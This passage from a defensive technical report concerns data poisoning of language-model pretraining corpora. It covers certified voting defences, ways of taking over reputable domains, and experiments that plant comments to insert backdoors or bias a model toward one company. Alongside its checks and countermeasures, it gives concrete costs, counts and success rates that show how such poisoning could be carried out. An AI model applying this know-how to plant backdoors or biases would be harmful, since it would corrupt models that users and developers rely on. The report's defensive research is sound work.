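| 7 | No limit |

Finer calculations can cover a few more sequences, but nowhere near 250 documents. This agrees with *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), which explains that differential privacy deals with changes to single inputs, while robustness to poisoning deals with changes to groups of data.

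A per-source cap can turn a guarantee about sequences into one about sources. If no source supplies more than *s* sequences, the guarantee for a whole source has an ε of at most *s* times the original. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and ten sequences per source, the ε for a source is 20, which allows the probability of an output to rise by a factor of 485 million. To get an ε of 2 for each source, the developers would need an ε of 0.2 for each sequence, which requires more noise. They could also define the guarantee for sources from the start, by limiting the combined effect of all of a source's text on the model in each training step.

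VaultGemma's weaker guarantee already comes with a large loss of accuracy. The model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, lists a score of 26.45% on a set of hard science questions where guessing would get about 25%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma gives a larger share of inaccurate facts than every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison, though part of the difference is because some of those models are twice its size. On science topics whose Wikipedia articles appeared after 2020, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

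### Voting on generated text

Classifiers can vote because they choose from a short list. Two language models can give equally good answers that differ in every word, so a vote on whole answers may have no clear winner. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) instead have the models vote on one token at a time. After each vote, every model must continue from the winning token, because an early change affects everything that follows. The guarantee for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

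They also distinguish stability, which means that poisoning can't change any token, from validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the earlier example with 700 votes against 200, an attacker has to change 251 models to make the runner-up win. If the harmful token has no votes, the attacker has to change 351.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. In half of the test cases, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call, almost the maximum possible with 500 models. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor took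 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

The guarantees for free text were much weaker. The researchers trained three models to be helpful and harmless on a set of human preferences divided into 20 parts. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the basic vote guaranteed that an average of 5.75 tokens would stay unchanged if one example was poisoned, but only a quarter of a token if nine were. Voting still helped against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preferences, cutting the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7%.

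These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. Each voter starts as a copy of the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every voter. To protect against that, the builder would have to pretrain each voter on its own part of the corpus.

The table shows what this would mean for FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, at the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter mentioned earlier. The figures are this report's own arithmetic and assume that the builder hashes whole sources and that every vote is unanimous.

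| Models | Tokens for each | Parameters in each | Most hostile sources withstood | Cost of one more than that, in $10 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 trillion | 75 billion | 5 | $60 |
| 100 | 150 billion | 7.5 billion | 50 | $510 |
| 1,000 | 15 billion | 750 million | 500 | $5,010 |

By the same ratio, one model trained on the whole corpus could have 750 billion parameters. Ten models of 75 billion might still be useful, but the guarantee would fail against anyone who controls six domains. With 1,000 models, the guarantee is worth something, but each model is tiny and all of them must run to produce each token. Making each one as good as the single large model would take about 1,000 times the text and computing power. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) raises the same objection and proposes certifying one model instead, which takes about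 four times the usual training computation in the simplest case. That would avoid the shortage of text, but quadrupling the computation needed to pretrain a leading model would be hard to justify.

A builder may sometimes need fewer parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets considerably larger guarantees from few parts by using knowledge of how each model learns, instead of assuming that one bad sample controls it. But the method covers only attackers who change labels, and the documents in a pretraining corpus have no labels.

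No one seems to have published a partition certificate for the pretraining of a generative model, or pretrained one with differential privacy at the level of whole websites. Partitioning is more practical for the small classifiers that filter a corpus, since they take little compute to train and give each document a single label. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) shows how to extend the guarantee to filters that give a numerical score instead. A builder could then prove that a few hostile sources in the filter's own training data can't change whether a given document passes.

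## How attackers take over reputable domains, and how to notice

A partition guarantee allows for only a limited number of hostile sources, and an honest source can become hostile after the builder approves it. If a magazine closes and a stranger registers its old domain, the domain keeps its links from other sites, its place on the builder's lists and its scores. Lever, Walls and colleagues call this inherited reputation "residual trust" in *Domain-Z* (2016).

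An attacker can get control of a trusted domain name in five main ways. In the table, a site's "standing" means its incoming links, age, rank, crawl budget and place on allowlists.

| Route | What the attacker inherits | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a lapsed name | The site's standing, though the registration date may be new | Usually new name servers, and often a new registration date |
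| Claiming an abandoned cloud service that a subdomain still points to | The parent domain's age and rank, one host's crawl budget, and the allowlist place if the list covers subdomains | Different content on that subdomain |
| Hijacking the owner's registrar or DNS account | The site's full standing, until the owner regains control | New name servers or network addresses |
| Buying a live site | The site's full standing, for as long as the buyer keeps it | Possibly nothing |
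| Compromising publishing software | The full standing of every affected site, until its owner cleans it up | New or altered text |

In the earlier guarantee for documents hashed one by one, each taken-over site counts as up to 2*c* changed parts.

### Lapsed registrations

For .com and other generic endings, a registrar must send the owner two reminders before a registration expires and one afterwards. It then deletes the name from the DNS, typically within 45 days. The owner can recover the name for another 30 days, usually at a higher price, and five days after that anyone can register it. The reminders don't always arrive, for instance because the owner's only contact address is on the expiring domain.

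Lever and colleagues describe two software projects that let a domain lapse. The developers of GIMP, a photo editor, forgot to renew gimp.org, but users noticed the outage in time for the developers to recover it. The operator of an unofficial software collection for Debian, a version of Linux, moved to a new domain and later gave up the old one. A stranger registered the old domain while many computers were still set to fetch updates from it.

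Websites can keep trusting a domain for years after the service behind it closes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes how criminals re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops still loaded code from that domain, and the criminals used it to steal customers' card details, according to a 2022 report.

Lever and colleagues measured this abuse by comparing 179 million domains that expired between late 2008 and mid-2015 with eight public blocklists and records of the domains that malware contacts. Of the domains on the blocklists, 27,758 (8.7%) were listed only after they expired. Malware contacted 238,279 domains, including some of those 27,758, only after they expired. Some of the 238,279 were probably innocent, since malware sometimes contacts harmless sites.

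Together the two groups contain 263,847 domains, about 0.15% of those that expired. Only 1.4% of the domains in the malware group ever appeared on one of the blocklists.

Companies called drop-catchers compete to register valuable domain names within seconds of their release. They tend to want names that are short or have many visitors. *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (Miramirkhani et al., 2022) argues that attackers can register some useful names without competition because drop-catchers have little interest in them. The $100 assumed earlier for an old domain may therefore be too high. If an attacker can get one for the ordinary $10 fee and the builder lets that domain supply 1,000 documents, the 250 needed in the gibberish experiment would cost $10.

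### The $60 attack on image datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates what it would cost to exploit expired domains in datasets that list addresses instead of storing content. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of image addresses with captions, so anyone training on it must download the images. If one of its domains lapses, whoever registers the name decides which images later users receive. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list.

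The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale in August. They left out names that speculators already owned, because buying one is often slow and expensive. To estimate how many images a fixed budget would cover, they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and simulated buying them in that order.

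At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. With $1,000 to spend, an attacker could have controlled the following shares:

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
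| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
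| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The figures for RefinedWeb presumably refer to the images it links to, because its text is distributed directly.

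Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few images could change a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model mislabeled the targeted picture for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter built on the model flagged a harmless picture as unsafe for 90% of the targets.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets released before 2023. For each dataset, they chose the three available domains with the most images and three others at random. Starting in August 2022, they logged every request for a year and answered image requests with a "not found" error, so nobody received poisoned data. They received about 15 million requests a month.

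Many of those requests came from ordinary web crawlers, so the researchers counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains, including some on each of the six. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for such addresses. Even by this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They offered to return the domains to their former owners, but nobody asked for one.

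They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC-3M, only one domain with more than ten images had both a new owner and visibly different images, and that owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

A dataset's maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing a hash of each image, so that users can discard any download that has changed. The maintainers of six of the datasets now do so. This check also discards many harmless images, because legitimate sites resize and compress their images. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

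### Why a fresh crawl is different

Text corpora such as FineWeb are safe from this attack because they contain the text itself. If somebody takes over a domain after the crawl, the saved pages stay the same. A user loses that protection by downloading the pages again from the listed addresses.

With a new crawl, the attacker doesn't know which pages the crawler will take, and those pages still have to pass the filters and fit under any cap. But the attacker can publish as many new pages as the crawl budget allows, rather than only replacing a fixed set of files. Common Crawl keeps an address for up to 13 months after last finding it, and its ranks change slowly, so a domain that disappears for two or three months may come back with most of its old rank.

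Hashes don't help much here, because legitimate pages change all the time and new pages have no earlier version to match. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl is harder to protect than an image list and call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". They suggest that users could accept content only if it appears on many different sites. For text, this rule would discard nearly all original writing and favour an attacker who posts the same document on many domains.

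A domain allowlist is more like the image lists, because the builder approves a domain once and then accepts whatever appears there later, even after the domain changes owner.

### Subdomains that point to abandoned cloud services

Organisations often run a temporary site on a rented cloud service and point a subdomain at it. If they cancel the service but forget to remove the subdomain's DNS record, they leave what *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) calls a dangling DNS record. An attacker who can claim the abandoned service can then show their own pages on the subdomain. If the record covers every possible subdomain, the attacker may also be able to choose the subdomain's name.

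*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) collects earlier estimates of how common dangling records are, ranging from hundreds of records in one study to more than 700,000 domains pointing to unused cloud addresses in another. More recently, researchers found about 10,000 subdomains with dangling records among Tranco's million most popular domains, so at most 1% of those domains were affected. All of these figures count vulnerable records or domains, most of which may never have been attacked.

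A group that security researchers call Hazy Hawk has exploited such records on well-known domains since at least 2023. Infoblox, which sells DNS security, reports in *Hazy Hawk* that the group took over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and hosted hundreds of malicious addresses on hijacked subdomains. Other victims included Deloitte, UNICEF and the University of California, Berkeley. Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023* also lists the state of Alabama, Australia's health department and University College London.

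The pages led visitors to fake virus warnings, malware and other scams. Infoblox reports that the group benefited from the parent domains' credibility and visibility in search results. A poisoner would want much the same advantages.

An allowlist that admits all of cdc.gov would automatically accept a hijacked subdomain. Registration records would not reveal the hijacking, because the domain's age and owner would be unchanged. Listing the exact hosts a reviewer has seen, such as www.cdc.gov, is safer. The builder can then give any other host under the domain the same low cap as a new site.

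### Hijacked accounts, sold sites and compromised software

Whoever can log in to a domain's registrar account can redirect the whole site. *Domijn* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) tested how well ten popular sellers of Dutch domain names protect these accounts. All ten had relatively effective basic security but fell short on more advanced measures, especially two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. The researchers expect other countries to do worse. They also found more than 1,000 sellers behind about 9,000 popular .nl domains, too many for a corpus builder to inspect.

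Hijackers have redirected prominent sites this way. *Domijn* mentions a registrar breach that affected the *New York Times* and twitter.co.uk. An owner is likely to notice quickly, but even a short hijack can put many of the attacker's pages into a crawl. If a crawler fetches 10,000 pages from a newspaper evenly over two weeks, and an attacker controls the domain for two of those days, about 1,400 of the saved pages would be the attacker's.

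Attackers can sometimes hijack a domain through another domain that the victim doesn't own. Lever and colleagues describe how a domain used by some of Benedictine University's name servers expired in 2012. A search marketing company bought it and sent visitors who relied on those servers to an advertising site. The university's other name servers still worked, so the redirects were intermittent, and the registration record for ben.edu never changed.

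An attacker can also buy a live site from its owner. The domain doesn't lapse, the old articles stay online, and the new owner can keep the same name servers and page design. Most such sales are ordinary business, so a builder who spots one can conclude only that the site's record up to that date reflects the previous owner.

Compromised publishing software is the biggest threat to per-source caps because it can affect thousands of unrelated sites at once. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, mention an attacker who bought the maker of a plugin for the publishing system WordPress, then released updates containing a hidden way into the sites that used it. The plugin had more than 20,000 active installations. If each was on a separate domain, a cap of one document per domain would still have allowed 20,000 poisoned documents, 80 times the number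 in the gibberish experiment.

Signals based on registration or DNS records can't help when attackers break into a site, since the real owner still holds the domain. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), a study of phishing, separates domains that attackers bought from legitimate ones they broke into, and corpus builders need the same distinction. After a break-in, corpus builders should remove the pages from the affected period but restore the site's standing once the owner has cleaned it up.

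### How Google dealt with expired domains

Search engines also rank pages partly by reputation, and spammers were exploiting expired domains to climb the rankings before most corpus builders had reason to worry about the practice. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "expired domain abuse", which Google defines as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to push low-value content up the search results. Google's example is a former medical site that now hosts casino pages. Sites that break the rule may drop in the results or disappear from them, and the owner can appeal against a manual penalty.

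Google still allows people to use an old domain name for an original site meant to serve readers, so its rule depends on the new owner's purpose and the value of the content. This works for casino spam but much less well for poisoning, because a poisoner may publish useful articles with a few harmful sentences in them. A corpus builder can use a simpler rule and withdraw the old reputation from every new owner, since honest owners lose only the head start it would have given them.

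### Five checks for a change of control

These checks take little enough work to run regularly on the domains that matter most, which are those on the allowlist or with a high cap.

1. When admitting a domain, save its registration date, expiry date, registrar and name servers. Save the domains that the name servers belong to and the cloud services that its subdomains point to. Keep a sample of pages as well.
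2. Look all of this up again just before each crawl, and once more afterwards to catch changes during it.
3. If the owner seems to have changed, reset the domain's reputation from that date. Pages captured earlier keep their old standing.
4. Compare the new pages with the saved ones for topic, language and template.
5. Put suspicious pages in quarantine, which means storing them outside the corpus until someone has reviewed the site. If nobody has time for that, treat it as a new domain.

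How often a builder can run the second check depends on the kind of record. Lever and colleagues reported that registries commonly allowed fewer than 1,000 registration lookups a day from one computer. At that rate, checking the 35 million domains in a typical crawl would take at least 96 years, while checking an allowlist of 537 sites would take less than a day. DNS lookups are much faster. At 500 a second, the limit Carlini and colleagues set themselves, checking all 35 million domains would take about 19 hours. A builder can therefore check every domain's name servers and look up registrations only for domains whose name servers have changed.

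The third check is easier if the builder stores a reputation for each period of ownership rather than for each domain name. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call such a period a DNS ownership epoch. They studied services that link an account to a domain and found that many never detect the end of an epoch. Maven Central, a store of Java software, verifies ownership of a domain once and then lets that owner publish under the name indefinitely. About 15% of its names depended on a domain registration that had since ended. Website security certificates expire automatically, and among those for new domains the figure was about 3%.

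The comparison is rough because the two groups of domains differ, but it supports giving allowlist entries an expiry date. The researchers also found 214 names on Maven Central that had new publications after someone re-registered the domain, but did not show that any of those publications were malicious.

A new owner can inherit a bad reputation too. Lever and colleagues mention that Facebook blocked links to a film company's newly bought domain because it had once been used to send spam. Builders should restore trust more slowly than they withdraw it, because an attacker can fake a change of owner to get a site off a blocklist. The new-domain cap is a sensible compromise for sites that appear to have changed owners.

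The right length for a quarantine is unclear. Lever and colleagues report in a table that domains reached a blocklist an average of 692 days after expiring, but in their text they give the delay as around a year. In either case, a clean first month is weak evidence that the new owner is honest.

### A domain that lapses between two crawls

Suppose a builder crawls a trusted gardening magazine in February and June and caps it at 1,000 documents. The magazine closes between the two crawls. The dates below assume that the registrar takes the full 45 days to delete its domain name.

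| Date | Event | What a check would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The first crawl saves 800 pages | Registered in 2009, usual name servers |
| 1 March | The registration expires | An expiry date in the past |
| 15 April | The registrar deletes the name from the DNS | Failed lookups |
| 15 May | The owner's last chance to recover it ends | Failed lookups |
| 20 May | The name becomes available and a stranger registers it | A new registration date |
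| 25 May | The stranger puts up 1,000 new pages in the magazine's old design | New name servers, familiar template |
| 10 June | The second crawl saves the new pages | The same |

A builder who checks only whether the domain works will find nothing wrong in June, and all 1,000 new pages could enter the corpus if they pass the filters. If the builder instead resets the domain to the new-domain cap of ten, at most ten of those pages would get in, and the February pages would stay.

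The domain name was missing from the DNS for 35 days, so checking it at least once a month would have revealed the lapse. The same check works for any generic domain that goes through the whole expiry process, however quickly someone registers it afterwards.

This check fails if the registrar sells the expired name before deleting it. If the stranger had bought the magazine's domain that way on 5 April, the registration date would still be 2009 and every lookup would succeed. New name servers might be the only visible change, and the stranger could avoid even that by keeping the old DNS provider.

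### False alarms and hidden owners

Honest sites change constantly, so no single sign of a takeover is reliable. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a later download, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one altered image. They examined a few thousand of these domains and none appeared malicious. In CC-3M, an exact comparison of images flagged two more domains that only seemed to have changed owners, because their DNS records had lapsed for a while and the original owners had re-encoded their images.

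How strict a filter should be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes a system for finding little-known but trustworthy domains. It rejects a site if its server changes, if its security certificate has expired at any point in the last two crawls, or if it shows a page of advertisements instead of content. That makes sense for someone who needs a clean list and can accept losing good sites. But a corpus builder who blocked every site that moved to a new hosting company would lose a lot of legitimate text.

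Requiring two signs of a takeover greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a builder monitors a million domains, attackers take over 1,000 of them in a year, and 5% of the legitimate ones change name servers. If a check for name server changes catches 90% of the takeovers, it flags 900 of them along with about 50,000 legitimate domains, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. Suppose also that 2% of the flagged legitimate domains and 80% of the flagged takeovers have changed topic or language. Requiring both signs leaves about 1,000 legitimate domains and 720 takeovers, so 42% of the alarms are real.

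These rates are invented, and an attacker who imitates the old site would avoid the second sign. The builder can therefore lower the cap after the first sign alone and quarantine only sites that show both.

Registration records seldom show whether an attacker has taken over a domain, because privacy services hide so many honest owners. A newly hidden name therefore isn't evidence of an attack. *Domijn* reports that the records for its test domains concealed most personal details. Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2016) add that registration data can be ambiguous even when a researcher has collected it. The registration date, registrar and name servers usually remain visible, and these are enough to reveal most cases in which a registration lapsed completely.

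Lever and colleagues tried to detect when a domain had changed owners from DNS data alone, using an algorithm called Alembic. It compares the domain's network addresses, how often people looked it up, and the administrator and main name server listed in its records in the days before and after a given date. Each of the three comparisons gives a score from 0 to 1, and a high total suggests a new owner.

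The researchers tested Alembic on 11,564 domains with 17,838 known changes of ownership. It could score only about a quarter of the changes, because the rest fell in periods with too few lookups. Small sites get few lookups, so Alembic would miss many of the domains in a web corpus. It would also miss a buyer who leaves the site's DNS records alone. If a privacy service hides that sale as well, the corpus builder can only look for changes in the text.

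## How attackers publish on reputable sites they do not control

An attacker doesn't need to take over a respected website if the site already lets other people publish there. Allowlists, reputation scores and per-source caps all assume that whoever runs a domain wrote its text, or at least approved it. They therefore give a reader's comment the same standing as the article above it. Text that a site's operator did not write is called third-party content, and an attacker can supply it in several ways:

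| Route | What the attacker needs | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | A comment form and sometimes an account | A few sentences on someone else's page |
| Forum post | Usually an account | Whole posts or threads |
| Guest article | An editor's approval | One article |
| Sponsored article | A fee and usually some approval | One article per payment |
| Rented section of a news site | A contract with the publisher | As many pages as the contract allows |
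| Syndicated copy | Acceptance by one news agency or press release service | The same text on many sites |

Each of these uses something the site offers on purpose, so its registration and DNS records show nothing unusual.

An attacker can get text onto some sites without posting anything. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) describes how spammers put their message in the web address of a popular site's search page. The site repeats the message in the title of the results page, even if the search finds nothing, and search engines may then list that page. This is probably a poor way to get text into a training corpus, because a results page with no results has too little text to pass most filters.

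### How many planted comments reach a corpus

Earlier work on poisoning through other people's sites concentrated on Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections instead, because they appear on many kinds of site and a program can post to them automatically. They estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a crawled page puts it into the finished corpus:

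P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage.

1. **Injectable.** The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system and found them on 3.4%.
2. **Captured.** They replaced real comments in the saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of these survived text extraction.
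3. **Not filtered.** Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed Dolma 3's filters.

The product is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which allows for a lower chance of inclusion than they measured.

Most of those 190,000 attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who looks for comment sections first would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

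The planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not noticeably improve. This is probably because the filters evaluate the whole page, so an attacker would gain more by choosing pages with good articles than by polishing the comment.

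### How far to trust the estimate

Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated comments work on their own copies of WordPress, the most common publishing system in their data, configured to allow anonymous posting. They did not post on real websites because that could have harmed the sites and their users. Real sites may have spam filters or moderators, or may have closed their comments years ago. A saved page does not reliably show any of this, so the 3.4% estimate may be too high.

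In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, 84,429 (22.6%) let people post without an account. If the attacker could post only on those pages and the other rates stayed the same, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000, still within the researchers' range.

The estimate also doesn't account for whether the crawler would collect a new comment. The researchers sampled pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but a new comment is collected only if the crawler returns to that page while the comment is still there. The researchers tested only Dolma 3's filters, and other builders' filters may be stricter or looser.

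The target of 250 may be too low for comments. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments would hold about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the total in the gibberish experiment's 250 documents. No experiment has shown that so little text is enough to plant a backdoor. A moderator could also easily spot a comment full of random tokens.

### What the comments do to a model

Short comments are better suited to the attack mentioned earlier that makes a model prefer one company to its rival. Graf and colleagues tested it with three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They mixed 40 of these into the training text and kept the other 20 for testing.

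They trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. To measure bias, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model, in percentage points:

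| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest models trained with 0.1% poison favoured the attacker's company about 71% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift at this poisoning rate, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions per pair, the two or three percentage points left in the 1.3-billion-parameter model could easily be noise.

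The earlier, tentative evidence that planted opinions depend on the share of poison comes from the 0.1% results, where model size made little difference. At 0.001%, the shift in opinion rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the models and their corpora grew. The shift at 0.1% had therefore probably reached a ceiling, and the total amount of poison may matter for opinions as it does for backdoors. The experiment can't confirm this, because larger models might also learn more from each poisoned example.

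The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive. If the poisoned share of the corpus does turn out to matter, the same rate in a trillion-token corpus would require posting about 5 million.

The poison in the table looked like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily find. Plain questions and answers without labels look more like real comments. Before fine-tuning, they worked about as well, shifting the largest model by 18.2 points at 0.1% poison. After fine-tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, so the version that is hardest to detect had no visible effect on the model users would encounter.

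Some builders have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, and Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. Rewriting destroyed nearly all the artificial attacks. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and the trigger for harmful answers in 6.7%. But the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

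### Why caps and allowlists miss planted comments

A per-source cap works by limiting a source with many poisoned documents, but an attacker who comments on many sites may need only one or two pages on each. Suppose one attacker puts 250 poisoned pages on their own domain. Another plants one comment on each of 250 reputable sites, and each site has 40 pages that pass the filters. The table shows how many poisoned pages remain if the builder chooses pages at random:

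| Cap per domain | Attacker's own domain | Comments on 250 sites | Honest pages kept from the 250 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 | 9,750 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 9,750 |
| 40 | 40 | 250 | 9,750 |
| 10 | 10 | About 62 | About 2,440 |

Caps of 100 and 40 pages per site remove none of the second attacker's poisoned pages. A cap of ten removes three-quarters of them, along with three-quarters of the clean pages. The attacker can get back to 250 poisoned pages by commenting on four pages per site instead of one, without paying any registration fees.

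Similarly, a reviewer who adds a newspaper to an allowlist after reading its articles also admits its comment section and any sponsored pages. If the corpus builder publishes the list, as makers of open corpora often do, attackers know which sites to post on.

A site must also count as hostile in a partition guarantee if an attacker can write on it. In the earlier example, where the guarantee covers up to 250 hostile sources, an attacker can exceed that limit by getting comments into the corpus from 251 sites, without registering any domains.

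### Separating comments from the page

Graf and colleagues proposed three defences for corpus builders but tested none of them. One is comment-aware extraction, in which the builder identifies the comment section in a page's HTML and removes it before extracting the text. WordPress appeared on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their larger count, so rules written for that system would cover most such pages. Even if the rules missed one comment in ten, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

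Removing comments from articles also removes corrections, questions the article left unanswered and readers' own experiences. On a forum, the discussion is the whole page, so removing comments would remove everything, including fixes for obscure software errors that may exist nowhere else. If the builder exempts forums, an attacker can post there instead.

The builder could instead keep the comments and filter them separately. A planted comment would then no longer benefit from the quality of the article above it. A length rule would remove many short comments, but detailed answers could still get in, and so could carefully written poison such as the forum answers in the attack on command-line assistants.

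Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. At the rates above, those pages are less than 1% of the crawl, so a builder could exclude them without losing much text. But the attacker could still open accounts and post on the other 77% of pages with comments. The sites that lost text would probably include many small blogs whose owners kept the default settings.

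### Comparing snapshots

The third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag those with new comments. This makes most sense for old pages, since ten new comments on a 2014 recipe warrant more scrutiny than ten on yesterday's news. The comparison can't help with pages the crawler has fetched only once, and an attacker can avoid it by commenting on a new article before the crawler's first visit. A builder who always kept the oldest copy would also lose later answers and corrections.

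Later copies of a page can also show what moderators removed. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studies AI systems that search the web while they answer. It argues that an attacker may have to post repeatedly in heavily moderated communities, while posts on niche forums and personal blogs may last longer. A comment meant to poison training data doesn't have to last as long, because it only has to be online when the crawler arrives. But if the comment is gone by the next crawl, the builder can delete it from the earlier copy too. This also removes comments that users deleted for innocent reasons, and it misses malicious comments that no moderator noticed.

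Site owners can make planting content harder by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues point out that a change by a platform as common as WordPress would protect a large share of the pages. Corpus builders can't control whether sites adopt these measures, but they could give more weight to sites that do.

### Limits by author and by claim

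A cap on each author would limit someone who uses one account to post on hundreds of pages. It works best within a single site, because most comment systems don't share accounts across sites. Open forms usually accept any name, so one person's 250 comments can appear to have 250 authors. Grouping by name also makes honest people with the same name share a cap.

A builder could catch a message spread over many sites by capping how often each claim appears. A program would group sentences that mean the same thing and keep only a limited number from each group, whatever domain they came from. If 250 comments on 250 sites recommended Citroën over Renault, a limit of ten per claim would remove 240 of them.

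The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same claim. A narrow definition treats praise for Citroën's suspension and praise for its fuel economy as separate claims, while a broad one would also cap comments from honest drivers who prefer Citroën. True statements are constantly repeated too, and hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report. Applying the limit only to comments and forum posts would exempt those reports and leave far fewer sentences to compare. It would still miss a backdoor whose documents make different claims and share only a trigger and a response.

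### Advertisements and paid articles

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on reputable sites doesn't work as a way to get text into Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, and most advertisements appear only after a script has run. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

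The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. About three-quarters of the slots displayed a frame from another site, and a frame's contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but the samples they inspected contained only Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, and nothing written by an advertiser.

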